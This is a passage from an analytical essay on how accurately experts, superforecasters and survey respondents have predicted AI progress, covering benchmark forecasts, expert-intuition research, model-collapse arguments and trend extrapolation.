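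The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. So the low forecasts for AI did not come from a general distrust of new technology.

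### A panel that answers every month

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys the same people repeatedly. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert in that wave gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 came very early in that period, but it doesn't refute the forecast, which didn't rule out a solution that year.

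Forecasts of coding ability went out of date within weeks. In a survey wave that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, which meant solving five of only 15 problems. One reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved only one problem each but three different problems between them, so AI's ability had improved less than the scores suggest.

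The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey in which panelists predicted results on a measure developed by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR estimates the length of software task, in hours of work for a human expert, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

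The experts' figure implies a doubling about every seven months, close to the long-run rate METR reported in 2025. The median expert's forecast therefore roughly matched an extrapolation of that trend, and actual progress was faster than both.

Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts on every question. In the same wave, the median superforecaster expected models to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Panelists also answered again a question from nine months earlier about AI's effect on society by 2040, using a scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

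### The survey for 2025

From late 2024 to early 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025, in a survey run by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Most found the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. They were not typical experts. While 73% claimed some professional or academic experience with AI, it was usually five years or less, and half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. The last column gives the share of people's 80% ranges that contained the true value, which should be about 80%.

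| Question | Earlier value | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is a human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
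| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

This is a good record on benchmarks, much better than that of the 2021 forecasts. These forecasters had several years of results to learn from and already expected rapid progress. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did not score significantly differently from those who expected it later.

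The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. Epoch AI notes that the survey's baseline was out of date and that the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents wrote that they had extrapolated from revenue doubling or tripling each year, but growth sped up and revenue rose almost fivefold. Even tripling the corrected baseline gives $19.2 billion, far below the result.

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have since launched a similar survey, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. It again covers benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. Its questions run to the end of the year, so it has no final scores yet.

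### FrontierMath from one surprise to the next

The median forecast for FrontierMath in that table was good because two opposite errors partly cancelled. When Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024, the best model scored about 2%. In December, while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored around 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3 had already passed the earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. Those who answered after the announcement were somewhat too optimistic.

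Other forecasters overreacted more. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), which had just 15 participants, the median forecast in February 2025 was 65.7%, 25 points above the outcome. Epoch AI's own analyst had thought 75% was a reasonable guess, since about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. In hindsight, he thought he had relied too much on the difficulty labels and read too much into o3's jump.

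Then progress sped up. In July 2025, Epoch AI added Tier 4, 50 problems harder than the rest, and the best score at launch was about 5%. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version.

There seems to be no published survey median for Tier 4 itself, but several forecasts for FrontierMath as a whole show how few people expected this. In December 2024, the small play-money prediction market *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* implied a 20% chance that a model would reach 80% by the end of 2026. By July 2025, the implied chance had risen to 57%. In 2025, only 23% of LEAP's experts expected the benchmark to be saturated by the end of 2030.

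A trend line would not have helped much here either. On the main set of problems, the best score rose by about 17 points in 2025, from o3's 24% to 40.7%. Another 17 points in 2026 would give roughly 57% by the end of the year, and models almost certainly passed that level on the easier tiers before they finished the hardest one. Straight lines fit percentage scores poorly because progress on a test often starts slowly, speeds up in the middle and slows near 100%.

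### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Forecasts have been most clearly too optimistic about machines that act in the physical world and about how quickly people adopt new technology. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road in 2020. Tesla started its first paid service, a small one in a single city, in June 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a LEAP question on the share of US ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will provide in 2027 and 2030, which will allow forecasts to be properly scored.

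AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions. By September 2026, it had settled five and judged four of them wrong. The four were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that radiologists would become unnecessary and three forecasts about 2025: that AI would write 90% of code, that it would be smarter than any human, and that AI agents would join the workforce. The one correct forecast was that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad. Because the site chooses predictions for their prominence, these results don't show how often experts are right in general.

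Economic forecasts are harder to check. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought that machines could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for, and that the share would reach 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The five-year forecast was for 2023, but it can't be checked because nobody measures what share of tasks machines could do. Actual use was far lower. In November 2024, generative AI assisted with about 4% of working hours in the United States.

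Before the underestimates that began with MATH, some forecasts of AI research had also been too optimistic, or at least not too pessimistic. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive signs that the crowd had expected faster progress than occurred.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares several groups' forecasts of AI progress since early 2025. He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. He found company leaders slightly too optimistic, estimating that what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the conclusion favors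 his earlier view, though he reports that his own numbers were too low.

The leaders' boldest claims cannot be judged yet. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Most LEAP forecasts are much more conservative. But in November 2026, even Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who were known for expecting rapid progress, moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They did so because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The most optimistic of them had previously given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. All of them now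 expect this in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

### What reasons did forecasters give?

A low forecast alone doesn't show why someone made it. They might expect large models to overfit, think a test looks hard, or be guessing about what companies will publish. Most of these forecasting exercises have published far more about the forecasts than about the reasons for them, but a few collected explanations.

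In the survey for 2025, a few dozen people explained their answers. Epoch AI found two likely causes of the low forecasts for the hacking test. Some people judged the test hard without looking at how fast scores were rising. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, since these would suggest their models were dangerous. People who gave low forecasts for computer tasks thought models were poor at handling images, although many of the tasks don't require looking at the screen. OpenAI also raised its risk rating for biological and other weapons sooner than respondents expected. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, and overlooked the help models could give to people with little training.

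Steinhardt reviewed the reasoning behind his forecasts as well as their accuracy. For MATH in 2023, he had listed the improvements he expected and how much each would add, and most of them happened. He had forgotten that larger models are usually also trained on more data, and had not thought of training a model on its own correct solutions, which he believes added several points. On MMLU, he had correctly expected most of the gain to come from larger models, and nothing in his reasoning suggests that he expected size to hurt performance.

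AI improved at forecasting itself faster than some forecasters expected. Robert de Neufville, who works for an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that he had doubted they could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, and that their success with open mathematical problems changed his mind. By the summer of 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters on Metaculus outscored the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The gap had been about 20 points a year earlier.

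None of these explanations mentions overfitting, parameter counts or the curse of dimensionality. But they come from a small, self-selected group, so such ideas may still have influenced other people. Murphy and colleagues analysed a much larger collection from LEAP, 1.7 million words of panelists' reasons for expecting fast or slow progress.

Classical statistics is also unlikely to be the general cause of these errors, given their pattern. Someone who believed that large networks generalize badly should have been too pessimistic about every task that relies on them. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were too pessimistic about text and code but too optimistic about games and robots. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the AI experts did. If training in classical statistics were the main cause of low forecasts, the experts should have done worse, because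 they are presumably much more likely to have studied the bias-variance trade-off.

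## Which expert judgements deserve weight in AI forecasts?

Tournaments can only score forecasts after the event, so someone weighing an expert's opinion today needs another way to judge it. Psychologists have studied when expert intuition is reliable, and the best-known account is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure, while Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement. Although they began on opposite sides, they compared their views and found that they agreed on most points.

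"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes skilled intuition as a form of recognition. An experienced nurse can notice that a newborn has a dangerous infection before blood tests show it, because she has learned the signs from earlier cases. Such skill develops only if the environment offers cues that reliably predict the outcome and people get plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting and neonatal nursing meet these conditions, but predicting share prices does not, because traders will already have acted on any reliable public cue.

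An expert's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, because people can't tell whether an intuition comes from real experience or a misleading shortcut. Skill at one task may also fail to carry over to a similar one, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Many professionals get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, which can make them overconfident about long-term ones, where feedback is slow and ambiguous. Statisticians can also have poor intuitions about statistics. In a study published in 1971, Amos Tversky and Kahneman asked statisticians and other specialists in research methods, including two who had written statistics textbooks, to choose sample sizes by intuition. They chose badly, ignoring rules they certainly knew.

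To test long-term forecasting, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 28,000 forecasts about international affairs from 284 experts (Long Now Foundation, 2007). Kahneman and Klein report that the experts were no better at long-term political forecasting than untrained newspaper readers, which they attribute to the unpredictability of the events. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that "foxes", who combined many small ideas and changed their minds readily, were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything. Years of experience made no difference, and expertise in the subject raised confidence more than accuracy.

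### Next month's experiment and the next decade

Machine learning looks like a good field for developing intuition, since many experiments finish within days and produce a clear score. There also seem to be cues that help predict the results. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models predict how 269 proposed changes would affect programs for eight machine learning tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half the variance in the results. About half of the changes were meant to make the score worse, which may have made the direction easier to guess.

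It is less clear that human researchers have learned to use such cues. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 specialists in language processing to judge which of two competing ideas from recent papers had done better on the published benchmarks. Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes per judgement. Their majority vote was right for 48.9% of the pairs, no better than tossing a coin. A language model trained on 6,000 other pairs and given a tool for searching the literature was right for 64.4%.

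With only 45 pairs, the standard error is about 7.5 percentage points, so the specialists' true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere between 34% and 64%. The best specialists on each topic averaged 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues picked them by their scores on these same pairs. If five people guess independently on nine pairs, the luckiest will get about 69% right on average, so 60% is not evidence of skill. The pairs were also chosen to be challenging, and the specialists might have done better at spotting hopeless ideas.

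People seem to learn something from running experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 24 human experts research tasks such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The experts designed the experiments, and an AI agent carried them out. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. AI models rarely did this.

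However, Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to give quick, reliable scores on a single graphics processor. Research at the leading companies uses far more hardware and often has no clean measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two AI models on four of the tasks, the models became about half as efficient, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

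Experts can't develop skilled intuition about AI capabilities ten years away. A researcher who makes ten-year forecasts will see perhaps three or four outcomes in a career, and the field's methods will have changed each time. An expert's hunch about 2036 therefore deserves very little weight, though a hunch about next month's experiment deserves some, especially if the expert has run many similar ones. Technical knowledge can still help identify what would have to happen before a capability is achieved. AI experts beat generalists on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament, but those questions were about outcomes only two or three years away.

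### Five questions about an impossibility argument

An argument can be sound even if its author's intuition is not. When someone argues that AI cannot do something, five questions help to decide how much weight the argument deserves:

- Does it give a ceiling on error, a floor under error, or an analogy? A ceiling limits how badly a system can do, so it can't show that the system will fail. A floor can show this. An analogy depends on how close the resemblance is.
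- Do its assumptions match the way people train these systems?
- Does it name a measurable outcome and a date?
- Has anyone checked it at the scale in question?
- How did its supporters treat results that went against it?

An argument that fails these tests can still have a true conclusion, but it gives little reason to be confident in it. Good negative arguments can pass. The 2017 work on parity, for example, analysed the gradient-based training used in practice and included supporting experiments. It did not need to give a date because it described a limit of the method, not a future event.

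### The 1992 critique, judged by the evidence of 1992

Geman and colleagues predicted that general-purpose networks would never have enough examples to master difficult perceptual tasks. The sample sizes they took from VC theory were sufficient to guarantee success, but not necessary for it. Otherwise they relied mainly on an analogy with older nonparametric methods. The analogy was reasonable at the time. Even Windows on Theory's *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, which calls them "completely wrong" in hindsight, grants that deep learning looks at first like one more predictive model with extra knobs. But the experimental support for the analogy came from one small test on digits.

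Their theory also assumed that training finds the best-fitting weights, which backpropagation does not guarantee. The abstract's assessment of the networks then in use was specific enough to check, but the claim that there would always be too few examples included no number or date.

The most obvious doubt about Geman and colleagues' 1992 paper would have concerned scale. Martin and Pittman had already tested a digit network with over twenty times as many weights as the largest one in the paper, and had found little sign that the extra weights did harm. Geman and colleagues published one contrary result, a dip in variance, but they attributed it to incomplete training without reporting a test of that explanation.

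A careful reader in 1992 could therefore have accepted the judgement about existing networks and doubted the long-range forecast. But that reader had no good reason to predict success with photographs of objects either, and so should have been very uncertain. This case is also a weak test of the five questions, because they were written with knowledge of the outcome.

### A 2026 argument about self-improvement

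A current argument is a fairer test. Some forecasts of very fast progress assume that AI systems will improve themselves with less and less outside help. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, argues that such systems would degenerate. In the paper's mathematical model, each generation learns from both outside information and the previous generation's output. The paper originally claimed to prove that the systems must collapse if the outside share shrinks to zero.

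One cause of collapse is that rare items drop out by chance, and they never come back if each generation learns only from a finite sample of the last one's output. If we define diversity as the probability that two randomly drawn items differ, it falls on average by a fraction 1/N each generation, where N is the number of samples per generation. With 1,000 samples, about 37% of the diversity is left after 1,000 generations.

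The result does limit that closed loop, but its assumptions don't match much of current practice. Zenil counts program tests, simulators and proof checkers as outside information, and developers use all of these. A model that learns from its own solutions after a checker has removed the wrong ones is not in a closed loop, even if it sees no new human text. Steinhardt credited this kind of training with several points of the improvement on MATH.

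A revised version of the paper drops the general claim. Suppose the outside share is 1/2 in the first generation, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on. It shrinks to zero, but the fraction of the original error that remains, ignoring sampling noise, is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1)

after t generations, so the error disappears too. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the error remains forever. The total amount of outside correction matters, and a shrinking share does not settle the question.

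Zenil therefore handles contrary results well. But the theorem includes no benchmark or date, and the exact calculation of lost diversity applies to repeated sampling from a list of items, not to training a large network. The theorem deserves weight as a warning against closed loops, but little as a forecast about AI research, where experiments keep supplying outside information. Some readers still took it as a forecast. Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* (2026) cited the paper in calling collapse "the most likely outcome". Readers of the capacity bounds had similarly treated theorems as forecasts in the 1990s.

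### Trusting the people who were right

Another approach is to trust the researchers who backed neural networks when they were out of fashion. This risks rewarding luck, because it picks experts by one famous success. LeCun had real evidence on his side when he complained that the field had abandoned neural networks. But researchers who were equally stubborn about methods that never worked seldom become famous, so nobody knows how many there were.

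The vindicated researchers also wrongly believed that deep networks needed unsupervised pretraining, which trains a network layer by layer on unlabelled data. The belief grew out of 2006 work in which Hinton and two colleagues successfully trained a deep network this way, and LeCun and others were obsessed with the method around 2007. In 2010, Dan Cireşan and colleagues trained large networks to read handwritten digits with ordinary backpropagation alone, using a graphics processor and distorted copies of the training images. Their best network misread only 0.35% of the MNIST test digits. The next year, Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Yoshua Bengio reported that networks could reach their best results without unsupervised pretraining if they used simpler units and had plenty of labelled data. AlexNet didn't use pretraining either, although its designers still expected it to help.

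The advocates were right that deep networks could work, but wrong about what training them required. Learning from unlabelled data later became central to language models, which partly vindicates the original interest in it. But developers train all the layers of a language model together, and they use unlabelled text because there is so much to learn from it, not because backpropagation would otherwise fail.

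Hinton's best-known forecast shows the danger of relying on reputation. At a 2016 conference in Toronto, he said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. The New Republic quotes him as adding, "It might be 10 years." Gans, who was there, recalls that two other leading AI researchers, Bengio and Richard Sutton, were on stage and did not object.

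Ten years later, the United States has a shortage of radiologists. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number in practice has grown by about 10% since the forecast and their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. At the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, the radiology staff had grown by 55%, to 400, by 2025, according to *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (Radiology Business).

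Hinton has since said that he meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. This claim is more defensible, but it would not have justified his advice to stop training radiologists. Radiologists also consult with other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes perform procedures. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Demand has also grown, partly because AI tools made imaging cheaper and faster. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

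Hinton's radiology forecast is a good example of fractionated expertise, because he knew a great deal about neural networks and much less about hospitals. People can see that the forecast failed because it had a date and a fairly clear outcome. A track record is useful when it covers many forecasts of a similar kind, including the failures.

### Extending the trend

Where cues are weak, a simple rule often predicts better than an expert. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. Mechanical rules did better than people in 63 of them and worse in 8, and the rest showed no difference. One advantage of rules is that they give the same answer whenever the facts are the same. For forecasts of technology, the simplest rule is to extend the current trend, and doing so was more accurate than the typical participant's forecasts in the 2022 tournament.

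A trend can change without warning. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time AI models' experiments needed to match the best human expert's results on each task. Between 2023 and December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14 months. After that it doubled every three months, and by September 2026 the best model needed less than half the expert's computing time. Nine months of growth multiplies efficiency by 1.6 at the old rate and by eight at the new one.

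Another measure from the same experiments shows no clear break. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared only the quality of the final results, the models' scores relative to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months throughout. A forecaster who extends a trend therefore needs some other basis for deciding which quantity matters.

The choice can change a forecast considerably. Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster rate into a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project. The median date for AI far beyond human ability moved from the middle of 2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation and give a reason why the trend might slow. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a truly new component, and progress may eventually require such ideas. (None of the human experts' submissions contained one either.)

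Forecasts should still start from the trend, preferably on several measures. An expert who expects a departure from the trend should be able to give a specific reason, such as a shortage of training text, a new training method or a test on which scores are already close to 100%.

### Where classical caution still works

Small samples are still unreliable. A classifier that gets 80 out of 100 test cases right probably has a true accuracy between about 72% and 88%. Narrowing that range requires more test cases, however large the network is.

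Classical guarantees also assume that new examples come from the same source as the training examples, and accuracy often falls when they don't. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from other hospitals. A network could also identify which hospital system an X-ray came from almost perfectly, and it could use this as a clue to the diagnosis because pneumonia was much more common in some hospitals' data than in others'. That clue is useless in a new hospital, which is one reason good test results did not quickly make radiologists unnecessary.

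Leakage, in which information about the test answers gets into training, makes a model look better than it is. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reported in 2023 that it had affected 294 papers in 17 fields. When they corrected the errors in research on predicting civil wars, complex machine learning models lost their advantage over logistic regression, a much older statistical method. AI researchers now take care to prevent leakage. Wen and colleagues tested their system only on pairs that included an idea published after its base model's training data ended, and Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret.

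Statisticians were too pessimistic about a related risk, that researchers who repeatedly used the same test set would end up choosing models that happened to suit it. If researchers had fixed a million models in advance and tested them on 10,000 images, the formula for a finite number of functions shows that every measured accuracy would almost certainly be within three percentage points of the true one. But that guarantee doesn't apply, because researchers design new models after seeing earlier scores.

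In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested whether researchers had overfitted to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets after about a decade of use. They collected new test images, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models kept nearly the same ranking, and improvements on the old images went with even larger improvements on the new ones. If researchers had mostly been fitting quirks of the old test sets, as statisticians had feared, the gains should have been smaller on the new images.

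Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. Separately, Rebecca Roelofs, Recht and others examined more than a hundred machine learning competitions and found little evidence of serious overfitting from reusing test sets. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a small, unintended change in the images seems to have mattered more than ten years of reusing the test sets.
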